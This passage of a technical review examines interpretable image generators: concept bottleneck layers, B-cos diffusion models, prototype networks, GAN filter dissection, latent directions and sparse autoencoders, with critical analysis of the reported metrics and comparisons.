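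Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced named concepts with random, meaningless combinations of activations and obtained nearly the same classification accuracy. With enough combinations, a later network can recover the original activations. CB-AE's decoder also learns to recover features from the concept layer, so low reconstruction error doesn't show whether the concept labelled "smiling" represents smiling.

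### The comparison with training from scratch

Kulkarni and colleagues compare their methods with the published results of Ismail and colleagues. The third row below gives the FID of each underlying generator without a concept layer, for comparison with the second row.

| Measure | Trained from scratch | CB-AE | Concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, GAN on faces | 25.6% | 47.3% | 51.1% |
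| FID, StyleGAN2 on faces | 9.10 | 9.52 | 7.65 |
| FID without the concept layer | 9.0 | 7.66 | 7.66 |
| Training time, StyleGAN2 (V100-hours) | 50 | 14 | 6 |
| Training time, diffusion model (V100-hours) | 240 | 29.5 | 8.3 |

CB-AE lowers image quality more than the layer trained from scratch does, although their FIDs are close, at 9.52 and 9.10. The two scores are not comparable because Kulkarni and colleagues tested CB-AE on 256-pixel faces, while Ismail and colleagues tested their layer on 64-pixel faces with a different generator. Relative to its own base generator, CB-AE raised the FID by 24%, whereas the layer trained from scratch raised it by about 1%. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge the larger drop in quality and attribute it to a difference in losses, since Ismail and colleagues also trained with the generator's usual loss, which rewards realistic images.

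After an intervention, the controller's images have an FID of 7.65, almost the same as the untouched generator's 7.66. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an intervention that changed nothing would also score 7.66.

The steerability figures also come from different experiments, with different generators and scoring classifiers. Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results with the released code, so they copied the 25.6% figure from the earlier paper and left its concept accuracy blank. Ismail and colleagues only switched concepts on, while Kulkarni and colleagues also counted changes in the other direction, such as from male to female, which may be easier for some concepts.

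CB-AE's 47.3% is also its best result across nine combinations of generator and dataset. It averages 29% and scores 10.5% with a StyleGAN2 trained on birds. With a simpler GAN trained on birds, it scores 19.9%, slightly below the 21.3% that Ismail and colleagues reported. The controller's 51.1% is typical of its nine results, which range from 41% to 68%. The evidence that retrofitting improves control is therefore much stronger for the controller than for CB-AE with swapped scores.

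On faces, CB-AE reached 40% to 47% with GANs but only about 24% with diffusion models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that CB-AE's several losses are harder to balance when the features are noisy. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues more broadly that a bottleneck inside the architecture suits single-step generators such as GANs better than diffusion models. Its method moves the concepts into the latent space where denoising happens.

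The 240-hour training time is an estimate. Ismail and colleagues had released code only for their GAN, so Kulkarni and colleagues used the time an ordinary diffusion model takes to train. The estimate is plausible because it equals the time Ismail and colleagues gave for their own 256-pixel diffusion model. Kulkarni and colleagues could time the released code for the GAN on faces, and there CB-AE trained 3.7 times faster than the earlier method and the controller 30.9 times faster.

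These savings apply only to people who already have a generator. Someone who first had to train a diffusion model for 240 hours would need 269.5 hours in total with CB-AE.

Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, ran the like-for-like test that is missing for images. They used one type of VAE that generates small molecules, and either trained it with a concept layer or added a controller afterwards. With ten concepts, the built-in layer switched on the wanted concept in about 32% of attempts and the controller in 19% to 20%, though the controller left more of the other concepts unchanged (67% to 68%, against 55% to 63%). With 35 concepts, the two switched on the wanted concept about equally often. These results may not carry over to images, and this VAE often produced invalid molecules, but they cast doubt on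 the idea that a controller steers better in general.

### Do gradient steps change the picture?

In principle, the gradient steps could satisfy the concept predictor without producing the concept. To avoid counting such cases as successes, Kulkarni and colleagues score the finished image with a separate classifier, a ViT-L-16 that is larger and more accurate than the ResNet18 that supplies the labels. About half of the controller's interventions fail this test, but the paper does not report how many of those failures satisfied the predictor.

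Two separate classifiers can still make the same mistakes. If both associate make-up with women, for instance, adding make-up to a man's face could count as a change of sex. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw ten faces at a time, some original and some edited, and clicked on those that matched a concept. Three workers judged each set, and the study used roughly 100 images for each concept and method.

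| Method | Smiling, classifier | Smiling, people | Female, classifier | Female, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-AE, swapped scores | 65.9% | 77.3% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| CB-AE, gradient steps | 76.6% | 78.7% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Concept controller | 77.4% | 77.4% | 26.9% | 19.9% |

People's judgements mostly matched the classifier's labels, so successful gradient steps usually change the face visibly. For "female", people accepted fewer of the controller's edits than the classifier did, but with about 100 images the difference could be due to chance. The study covers only two easily recognised concepts and does not test whether the edited face is still the same person.

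In the molecule experiments, a program checks exactly whether a concept, such as a ring of four atoms, is present, so the results don't depend on a classifier that an edit could fool. The controller switched concepts on in only 13% to 20% of attempts and off in 35% to 45%. Part of the shortfall may come from the controller's predictions, which were right only 64% to 77% of the time, and from edits that made molecules chemically invalid. Allowing larger changes to the features also involved a trade-off between reaching the wanted concept and preserving the others.

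Text generation has a similar problem. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) compares ways to choose the concept code for a text generator and finds that using a prior, a model of which codes are typical, consistently beats the tested methods that only invert the concept classifier. The search of Kulkarni and colleagues has no prior over features and instead relies on the limit $\epsilon$ to stay near features that the generator produced itself.

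### What "inherently interpretable" covers

Kulkarni and colleagues call CB-AE inherently interpretable because it becomes part of the generator. The image depends on $c$, so changing $c$ can change the image. They do not claim this for the controller, a probe paired with a steering method, since it predicts concepts from features that $g_2$ would use in the same way without it.

The distinction holds even though the original generator learned without concepts, because what a network computes depends on its current weights and connections, not on the order of training. In the combined network, $g_2$ receives only what the decoder rebuilds from $c$. This makes only the combined network interpretable. Its images differ from the original generator's, as the rise in FID from 7.66 to 9.52 indicates, so CB-AE's concept scores do not explain how the original generator generated a face.

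The frozen parts also limit what the layer can do. If $g_2$ cannot draw a certain kind of hat from any features, adding "hat" to the concept list will not help. A generator trained with the concept layer from the start can adapt all its weights to the concepts.

CB-AE also can no longer be called inherently interpretable when it uses gradient steps, because the changed features $w^*$ bypass both $c$ and the decoder. Its encoder then serves the same function as the controller. This is why the FID returns to 7.67. CB-AE reaches 61.7% steerability on CelebA-HQ with gradient steps, compared with 40.3% when the image passes through the concepts.

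Even in that mode, most of $c$ has no label. Besides the 40 unlabelled entries, the sum of each pair of scores is also unconstrained. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so $(2, -1)$ and $(5, 2)$ both give a 95% chance of a smile. Their sums are 1 and 7, and the decoder could use the sum to encode hair length, for example. The concept loss does not depend on the sum, and swapping the scores leaves it unchanged. With eight concepts, $c$ has 56 numbers, but the labels directly constrain only the eight differences. Kulkarni and colleagues do not measure how much the image depends on the rest of $c$.

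Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CoCo-Bot*, remove the unlabelled entries, arguing that a model is hard to control reliably if it depends on features nobody observes. They train an energy-based model with one energy for each concept. To make an image, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the combined energy until they reach features for a finished StyleGAN2. Eight yes-or-no concepts allow only $2^8 = 256$ combinations, so the differences between two faces with the same concepts have to come from the starting noise. Their claim that all information passes through named concepts therefore cannot be quite right.

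The gain was also small. In their own comparison on 5,000 images, the intended concepts appeared in 75.7% of cases, against 74.4% for CB-AE, and the FID was 9.74 against 9.77.

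## Diffusion models built to account for their own output: B-cos layers

A concept layer covers only a fixed list of properties, but a prompt can contain any word. Text-to-image models tend to leave out part of what the prompt asks for, such as the hat in "a penguin with green hat". *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a diffusion model whose calculations let a person split each image into contributions from the words of its prompt. The model uses B-cos layers, which *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced for image classifiers.

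### How a B-cos unit responds

An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds up the products. The result equals $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos(x,w)$, where $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A B-cos unit fixes the length of $w$ at 1 and raises the cosine to a power $B$, while keeping its sign:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \lVert x\rVert\;|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\;\mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x,w)\big)$$

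A B-cos unit's response is the ordinary response multiplied by $|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}$. For example, if $B = 2$, the input has length 2 and the cosine is 0.5, an ordinary unit with weights of length 1 gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and the B-cos unit gives $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. If the cosine is 1, both give 2.

A B-cos unit therefore responds strongly only when its weights and its input point in nearly the same direction. Larger weights can't make up for a poor match, so training that rewards strong responses aligns the weights with patterns in the input that matter for the task. Böhle and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters of points. In an ordinary linear classifier, the best weights for one cluster depend on where the other lies, because they describe the boundary between the two. With a high $B$, the best weights point at their own cluster wherever the other one is.

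Raising the cosine to a power also makes the layer nonlinear, so the network doesn't need ReLUs. Böhle and colleagues put B-cos layers into several standard classifiers and report ImageNet accuracy similar to the originals'.

### One matrix for each input

For a given input, the factor $|\cos|^{B-1}$ is a single number for each unit. Multiplying each unit's weights by its number turns the layer into an ordinary matrix $\widetilde W$. A network of $L$ layers is then a product of matrices, which one can multiply out:

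$$f(x) = \widetilde W_L \cdots \widetilde W_2\,\widetilde W_1\,x = W(x)\,x$$

The matrix $W(x)$ is different for every input. Xing and colleagues also write an image as a sum, but they have to divide each layer's constants, called biases, among the terms. B-cos layers have no biases, so the sum has no remainder.

As an example with $B = 2$, let the first layer have two units with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the second layer one unit with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$. The input $(3, 4)$ has length 5. It points in the same direction as the first unit's weights and is perpendicular to the second's, so the first layer outputs $(5, 0)$. This vector has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6 with the last unit's weights, so the network outputs $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$. For this input, the two layers multiply out to the single row $(0.216,\ 0.288)$. The first entry of the input contributes $0.216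 \times 3 = 0.648$ and the second $0.288 \times 4 = 1.152$, which add up to the output of 1.8.

These contributions add up exactly to the output but, like Xing and colleagues' basis functions, they don't predict the effect of removing an entry, because that also changes $W(x)$. Changing the input to $(0, 4)$ lowers the output by 1.75, to about 0.05, although the missing entry had contributed only 0.648.

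In a text-to-image model, $x$ is the list of the prompt's tokens, each with its own vector $x_i$. The image is then a sum of arrays, one for each token. Bernold and colleagues add up each array over all pixels and colour channels, and call the token's share of the total its relevance score:

$$S_i = \frac{\big|\sum_{\text{pixels, channels}} W(x)_i\,x_i\big|}{\sum_j \big|\sum_{\text{pixels, channels}} W(x)_j\,x_j\big|}$$

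If three tokens have totals of 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 60%, 30% and 10%. The full matrix would be too large to store, but a single backward pass through the network gives every token's score.

Some other methods remove a word from the prompt, generate the image again and compare the two results. Bernold and colleagues object that this doesn't directly explain the original image. But as the toy network shows, users still have to delete a word and generate the image again to see what deleting it would do.

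### Rebuilding Stable Diffusion

Bernold and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and replaced the linear and convolutional layers of its U-Net with B-cos layers. They also had to change much of what surrounds the U-Net, because the explanation of an image leaves out any influence that doesn't come from the prompt. For example, they used a deterministic sampler because many samplers for diffusion models add fresh noise after every step.

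Stable Diffusion passes the prompt through CLIP's text encoder, which mixes information between tokens. The vector for "penguin" might then contain information from "green", which would make a score for "penguin" hard to interpret. Bernold and colleagues instead used the vector that CLIP assigns to each token before any mixing. They also masked the prompt's start and end markers and the padding that brings it to a fixed length.

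The words influence the image through cross-attention layers. At each position in the image, such a layer computes a weight for each token and takes the weighted sum of the tokens' transformed vectors. Bernold and colleagues made the transformation a B-cos layer and treated the attention weights as fixed numbers. The prompt also influences those weights, which is another reason a word's contribution differs from the effect of deleting it.

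The model encodes each pixel's colour in six channels, $(r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b)$, instead of just red, green and blue. With three channels, black is $(0, 0, 0)$, and a B-cos unit cannot respond to a vector of length zero. Dark red and bright red also point in the same direction, so the cosine cannot distinguish them. With six channels, black becomes $(0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)$. This encoding suits images, whose values lie between 0 and 1, better than noise, whose values average zero, so the main model predicts the clean image at each step instead of the noise.

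Bernold and colleagues ran a small experiment. They left out the autoencoder that lets Stable Diffusion work on compressed images, and generated 64 by 64 pixel images directly. They trained on 100,000 captioned pictures from LAION, 20,000 each of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. Training took three days on a single RTX 4090 graphics card and ran for one million steps of three images each, or about 30 passes through the data.

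Besides the prompt, the diffusion model still takes in the noisy image and the number of the current step. Both act like biases when the output is divided among the prompt's words, so the division that was exact in the toy network is approximate in the diffusion model.

### Image quality against ordinary layers

For comparison, Bernold and colleagues trained an ordinary version with the same settings. Its layers have the same shapes but include biases and no B-cos features, according to *B-Cosified Stable Diffusion Version 2*, the documentation of Nicola Bernold's code. Two more B-cos versions kept CLIP's full text encoder, one predicting the clean image and the other the noise.

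Bernold and colleagues computed the FID from 100,000 generated images for each version. On a poster about the work, they conclude that B-cos networks can produce results similar to the ordinary network's, that predicting the clean image lowers quality, and that leaving out the text encoder slightly improves the FID. In the paper, they acknowledge that the approach currently reduces generative performance.

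Most of the loss thus seems to come from predicting the clean image rather than from the B-cos layers. But there was only one ordinary model, so it is unclear whether an ordinary network would have lost as much from the same change.

The version that predicts noise makes better images, but its explanations of them are much worse. When Bernold and colleagues rebuilt one of its penguin images from the prompt's contributions, the result looked like noise. After they added the starting noise back in, a vague penguin appeared, but its beak and feet were bright blue instead of orange as in the actual image. The end-of-prompt marker also contributed more than the actual words, and 70 padding tokens together made up about 45% of the total.

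Training larger models would be expensive. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) note in *B-cosification* that training B-cos networks from scratch is becoming infeasible, and they convert existing networks instead. It is not yet known whether a large diffusion model would still work after such a conversion.

### Do the scores track the prompt?

Bernold and colleagues first checked how much of the image the words account for. If they accounted for all of it, $W(x)\,x$ would reproduce the image. For "a penguin with green hat", generated in four steps, the reconstruction was noticeably darker than the original, so part of the image came from elsewhere. They corrected for this by dividing each colour channel by the sum of that channel and its complement, which should be 1. The mean squared error was then 0.0045, or a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range.

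This correction makes the account look more complete than it is. Suppose a pixel's red value is 0.6 and its complement is 0.4, but the words account for only 0.3 and 0.2. The corrected value is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, a perfect match, although half of the signal is missing. The low error shows that the words' contributions to this image have the right proportions, but not that they add up to the whole image.

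The average scores across the training captions are plausible on the whole:

| Token | Relevance | Token | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| muffins | 30.1% | and | 6.2% |
| flamingo | 27.8% | white | 4.9% |
| banana | 20.6% | a | 3.0% |
| penguin | 17.1% | cute | 2.3% |
| cat | 15.6% | stock | 1.3% |

"Stock" usually describes a picture's licence, so its low score makes sense. The scores also correlated only weakly with how often a token appeared (−0.145). But "white" scored lower than "and", even though it should matter more to a picture.

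Caption length may explain part of the pattern. The scores in a caption add up to 100%, so a token averages 25% in a caption of four tokens and 5% in a caption of twenty. Words such as "a" and "to" are probably more common in long captions, which would lower their averages even if every token in a caption contributed equally.

Another weakness of the formula is that it adds up the channels before taking the absolute value. A word that raised red by 0.2 and lowered the complementary channel by 0.2 would get a total of zero, even though it changed the colour. In a complete image, the six channels add up to 3 at every pixel, whatever the image depicts.

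The most direct evidence about following the prompt is a single failure. The model was asked for a shark but drew none, and "shark" scored 0.18%. Bernold and colleagues say that the method "reliably identifies" such images, but one case is far too little to support that claim, particularly since sharks were not among the five subjects chosen for training. A proper test would have people mark which words from the prompt each image depicts, across many images, and then check whether low scores predict the omissions.

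A few edited prompts give some further support. Replacing "flamingo", which had a high score, with "pizza" changed the picture completely, and "fluffy" had very low scores in many images, as if the word had no effect. However, a high score doesn't mean the model drew the right thing. Bernold and colleagues suspect that the model associates purple with "flamingo", because one picture had a purple cloud in the corner. A check based on these scores could detect that a shark is missing, but probably not that it is badly drawn.

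According to the abstract, the explanations also highlight the pixel regions each token influenced. But the experiments report only one number per token, and the poster lists attribution to pixels as a next step.

### An exact account without stable features

B-cos layers are interpretable in the sense that a person can compute exactly how much each input contributed to an output, apart from the gaps that the diffusion process adds. "Interpretable" can also mean that an internal feature stands for the same thing in every image. The filters of Li and colleagues and the named concepts of Ismail and colleagues are supposed to work this way, but B-cos layers don't guarantee it.

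Böhle and colleagues can compute $W(x)$ for a unit in the middle of a network, as well as for the output, to show which parts of an input made that unit respond. But, as with the top-$k$ rule, training does not require the unit to respond to the same thing in every image. $W(x)$ accounts exactly for the unit's response to each image even if what it responds to varies between images.

*FaCT* (2025) combines the two kinds of interpretability in a classifier. It adds sparse autoencoders without bias terms to a B-cos network to extract concepts, and uses the B-cos arithmetic to trace each concept back to the pixels and forward to the decision. The autoencoders are needed because B-cos layers don't supply readable concepts by themselves.

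### Prototypes inside and outside the generator

A prototype is a stored vector that represents a typical piece of an image, such as a texture in a scan. A prototype layer compares the patches of a new image with its stored vectors, so a person can see which prototype each patch resembles. This explains an image by its similarity to training data, whereas the B-cos model explains it by the words of the prompt.

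In *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, Dey and Saikia (2026) trained a diffusion model on 11,860 scans and used it to generate breast MRI images of 256 by 256 pixels, with an FID of 1.39. They then applied three prototype networks to the finished images. These networks took no part in generation, so they explain the images only afterwards and could not have affected the FID.

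Dey and Saikia rate the explanations with a "faithfulness" score:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{NIS}_j(x)\cdot \mathrm{corr}(p_j, x)$$

Here $m$ is the number of prototypes, $\mathrm{NIS}_j$ is the share of influence that the network assigns to prototype $p_j$, and corr is the correlation between the prototype and the matching region. EPPNet scored 0.1534, ProtoPool 0.1420 and ProtoPNet 0.0965. The shares add up to 1 and a correlation is at most 1, so $F$ cannot exceed $1/m$. A score of 0.1534 is therefore possible only with six prototypes or fewer, and scores are not comparable between networks with different numbers of prototypes.

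More seriously, the formula does not include the diffusion model. A scan from any other source would be scored the same way, so a high score can show that an image resembles the prototypes, but not that the prototypes explain how the model made it.

In *Patronus* (Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli, 2025), a prototype network serves as an encoder that extracts patterns from image patches, and a diffusion model generates images from those patterns. Because generation depends on the prototypes, a person can follow where and when each pattern emerges during denoising. *Patronus* also revealed an accidental correlation between hair colour and smiling that the model had learned from its training data. *Prototype-Guided Diffusion* (2025) integrates prototypes more closely with the diffusion model by learning patch prototypes during the model's training and using them to guide the denoising steps.

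## What post-hoc analysis finds in ordinary generators

Generators trained without interpretability constraints also contain interpretable features. In an ordinary GAN, some filters are active wherever the image shows a tree, and some single values control only hair colour. Researchers find such features after training and test them by changing activations. The built-in structure of the designs described so far adds less if an ordinary generator already has most of it.

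### Matching filters to objects

In *GAN Dissection*, David Bau and colleagues examined Progressive GANs, a type of generator older than StyleGAN, trained on photographs of churches, bedrooms, kitchens and other scenes. They generate images and run a segmentation network that recognises 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of objects and 25 materials. They then enlarge a filter's feature map to the size of the image and mark every position where the activation exceeds a threshold. The match between filter $u$ and concept $c$ is the intersection over union, or IoU:

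$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_{\text{images}} |A_u \cap S_c|}{\sum_{\text{images}} |A_u \cup S_c|}$$

Here $A_u$ is the set of marked positions and $S_c$ the set of positions that the segmentation network labels as $c$. For example, take a 4-by-4 image with these activations on the left and a tree at the positions marked 1 on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0.7&0.9\\0&0.3&0.8&0.6\\0.1&0.1&0.4&0.7\\0&0.2&0.1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

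The tree covers six positions, and with a threshold of 0.5 the filter is active at five. Four positions are in both sets and seven are in at least one, so the IoU for this image is $4/7 \approx 0.57$. If the filter is also active at three positions in a second image that has no tree, the score over both images falls to $4/(7+3) = 0.4$. Bau and colleagues choose each threshold on a separate set of images so that the active region gives as much information as possible about the label.

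One filter in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, shape and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 filters matched tables or parts of tables. Filters that matched objects were mainly in the middle of the network, with almost none in the first layer and many in layers 4 to 7. Filters from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

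Readability also rose with image quality. When the discriminator received statistics about the variety within each batch of images, the images became more realistic, and the generator's filters matched over 40% more kinds of object, part and material. The comparison covers a few variants of one GAN, but it gives no sign that better images require a less readable generator.

A filter counted as a match if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and it labelled 75% of the pixels correctly. These thresholds are so low that two unrelated regions, each covering a tenth of the image, would pass. On average, they would overlap on 1% of the image, giving an IoU of $0.01/0.19 \approx 0.053$, and agree on 82% of the pixels. A check with human workers is therefore more convincing than the count of matches. For 201 of the 512 filters in one layer of a living-room generator (39%), at least half of the workers' descriptions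 used the same word. The automatic method labelled 154 of these filters, and most raters accepted its label for 149. Li and colleagues report no comparable count for their interpretable GAN, so it is unclear how many more readable filters their loss produces.

### Switching filters off and on

A high IoU shows that a filter is active where trees appear, but not that it draws them. To test this, Bau and colleagues set a group of filters to zero and segment the new image. They also set the same filters to a value typical of places where the object is present. The average causal effect is the difference between the two results:

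$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ indicates whether a pixel belongs to the concept. If trees cover 30% of the tested positions with the filters on and 5% with them off, the effect is 0.25. (They divide this by the concept's usual share of the image, so that rare objects are comparable with common ones.)

Most objects depend on several filters, and there are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 filters from 512, too many to test. Bau and colleagues therefore give each filter a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient steps to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. They then use the 20 filters with the largest weights.

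Switching off 20 filters removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that the generator has learned which objects are optional, since nearly every conference room in the training photographs has chairs and nearly every bedroom has a window.

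The effect of switching filters on also depended on the surroundings. Setting the same 20 "door" filters to the same values produced doors whose size, angle and style suited the building, but produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The change at layer 4 grew as it passed through the later layers when it led to a visible door, and had weaker effects near trees and sky. Switching on filters that match "door" therefore may not produce a door, because the result also depends on how later layers process the change.

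### Removing the filters that cause faults

Some filters produce visible faults instead of objects. Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes looking at the ten images that activated each filter most, and identified 20 of the 512 filters as faulty. They then generated 10,000 images in which these filters were highly active and compared them with 50,000 photographs.

| Filters switched off | FID |
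|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 chosen by a person | 27.14 |
| 20 chosen automatically | 27.6 |
| All 30 from both lists | 26.1 |
| 20 at random | 43.17 |

The automatic method described in a supplement to *GAN Dissection* computes a separate FID for each filter, using the images that activate it most, and removes the 20 filters with the worst scores. Human raters also preferred the repaired image to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% when random filters were removed.

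The FID fell by 37%, but only for images chosen because the faulty filters were active in them. Many ordinary samples would have little to repair, so the average improvement over all images is probably much smaller. For the same reason, the repaired score can't support the claim that this simple change "beats state-of-the-art GANs". The random control does show that these particular filters caused the faults, and that the generator could lose 20 others without harm.

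### Directions and style settings

Age and pose have no region for a segmentation network to outline. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, instead look for directions in StyleGAN's intermediate vector $w$. They draw many random latent codes, compute $w$ for each and find the principal components of the results. To edit an image, they use

$$w' = w + Vx$$

where the columns of $V$ are the principal components and the user sets the entries of $x$, which start at zero. The original latent code varies equally in all directions, so its own principal components would be arbitrary. The small network that computes $w$ stretches some directions more than others, and this gives the analysis something to find.

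In the models that Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes of pose and viewpoint were confined to the first 20 components, and the first 100 of 512 were enough to describe overall appearance. A person still has to vary each component and name its effect. The second component for faces turned the head but also changed the apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers turned the head with fewer other changes.

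Other side effects remained. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, perhaps because marketing photographs show sports cars there, and the lipstick edit had little or no effect on male faces. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) confirm that these edits can be highly entangled. They improved the edits by replacing principal component analysis with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources instead of directions of greatest variation.

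SeFa needs no sample images. As Zhou explains, it finds the unit-length directions $n$ that make $An$ longest, where $A$ is the matrix that converts the latent code into a layer's settings. Edits in these directions change the settings most, and a standard calculation gives the directions exactly. But a large change in the settings may not correspond to anything a person would name, so SeFa's directions also have to be inspected one by one.

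Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, study the settings themselves. In StyleGAN2, each filter has its own setting that scales its effect, whereas an entry of $w$ influences every filter in a layer. A generator of 1,024-pixel faces has 6,048 of these settings, plus 3,040 for the layers that convert features to colours. On the DCI disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect, the latent code scored 0.31, $w$ 0.54 and the settings 0.75.

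To find out how local the settings are, Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 images and computed where a small change in each setting would alter the image most. If a region such as the mouth covered n positions, they counted how many of the n most affected positions lay inside it. They called a setting local if the same region matched best in most images and the second most common best match came up at most half as often.

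| Generator | Settings tested | Local settings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

The centred faces had the highest share, as one might expect, since the earlier designs also worked best on aligned images. But alignment may not explain the whole gap, because the three generators also differ in resolution and a different network segmented the faces. None of the 3,040 colour settings was local.

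This test measures where a setting acts most strongly, not how much it changes elsewhere. If a mouth covers 30 positions, a setting whose 30 strongest effects all lie in the mouth gets a perfect match, even if it slightly alters the other 994 positions of the 32-by-32 grid. Collins and colleagues' edits, which copy many settings at once, had poor locality ratios, but the single-setting edits that Wu and colleagues show look much cleaner.

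Wu and colleagues also searched for settings that control a named attribute. They compared the average settings of faces that have the attribute with the average over all faces. Of 26 attributes, 16, including grey hair, had at least one setting that controlled them. "Young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones" had none. When they used only 20 example faces and restricted the search to the relevant region, a correct setting ranked among the top five in over 92% of trials for the three attributes tested. Changing gender, grey hair or lipstick with a single setting affected other attributes less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN did for the same change in the target attribute.

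### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

*TIDE* attributes the mixing of concepts in single neurons to superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. It is a small network that converts an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of features $h$ and back:

$$h = S(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x_{\text{rec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

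Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x_{\text{rec}}$. The function $S$ keeps only a few features, often using the same top-$k$ rule that Xing and colleagues built into their generator. Here the rule acts on a copy of the activations, so the generator doesn't change. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(3, 4)$ can be written with two features, using the first two directions, or with a single feature of value 5, using the third. For the activation $(3.2, 4)$, the best value for the third direction alone is 5.12, which gives $(3.07, 4.10)$ and leaves an error of length 0.16 that no feature represents.

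*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the diffusion model Flux 1. Its autoencoders work on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. An automated procedure then uses images to interpret the features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations accurately, and their features were easier to interpret than the model's single neurons.

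Shabalin and colleagues intervene by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates an image, and they report that this steers the result. In the small example, adding 2 units of the third direction turns $(3.2, 4)$ into $(4.4, 5.6)$. This does not change the part of the activation that the dictionary could not explain, whereas with CB-AE, reconstruction errors affect every image.

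They also tried a quite different dictionary called ITDA, whose directions are activations that occurred in the data. Its features were about as easy to interpret as those of the autoencoders, so ease of interpretation can't show which dictionary describes the features that Flux 1 uses.

Where the autoencoder is attached also matters. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) presents experiments on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, treating each prompt token's vector as a separate sample, and describes how strengthening one feature there steers the image. Such a feature belongs to the model's representation of the prompt and explains little about how the denoising network draws the object.

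Diffusion models raise a further difficulty because their activations change from one denoising step to the next. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct will represent whatever lowers the reconstruction error. If the noise level accounts for most of the variation in an activation and a small object for very little, representing the noise level well would reduce the error more than having a feature for the object.

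### Asking questions about activations

A dictionary gives a person thousands of directions to inspect and name. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) instead train a language model, which they call a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, to answer questions about an image while a diffusion model is still generating it.

Yamamoto and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the diffusion model, with 28 steps per image. At a given step, one of its layers holds 1,024 vectors, one for each patch of the image. A small convolutional network condenses these into 64 vectors, which replace 64 placeholder words in the input to Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model. A question follows, such as what colour the letter is. The team generated 500,000 images and about 2.5 million questions with answers, and trained a separate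 oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21.

The test used 1,000 new images. Half of the questions were about details the prompt specified, and half were about details the diffusion model had filled in. The table gives the share of correct answers at step 6, as judged by a language model that had not written the training questions.

| Source of the answer | Details in the prompt | Other details |
|---|---|---|
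| Oracle without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle with another image's activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model shown the unfinished image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The activations clearly contain information about the final image that is hard to see in the blurry intermediate image. For details not in the prompt, they raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points, but guessing alone gave over half of the final score, and the oracle was still wrong a third of the time. For details in the prompt, a language model that read only the prompt scored about 80% to 90%, so a user who has the prompt is better off reading that.

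The oracle's accuracy improved little after step 6 on questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint, but it improved a lot on questions about textures, clothing and colours. This suggests that the model settles the composition first. Yamamoto and colleagues caution that a low score may mean either that the activations lack the information or that the oracle cannot read it.

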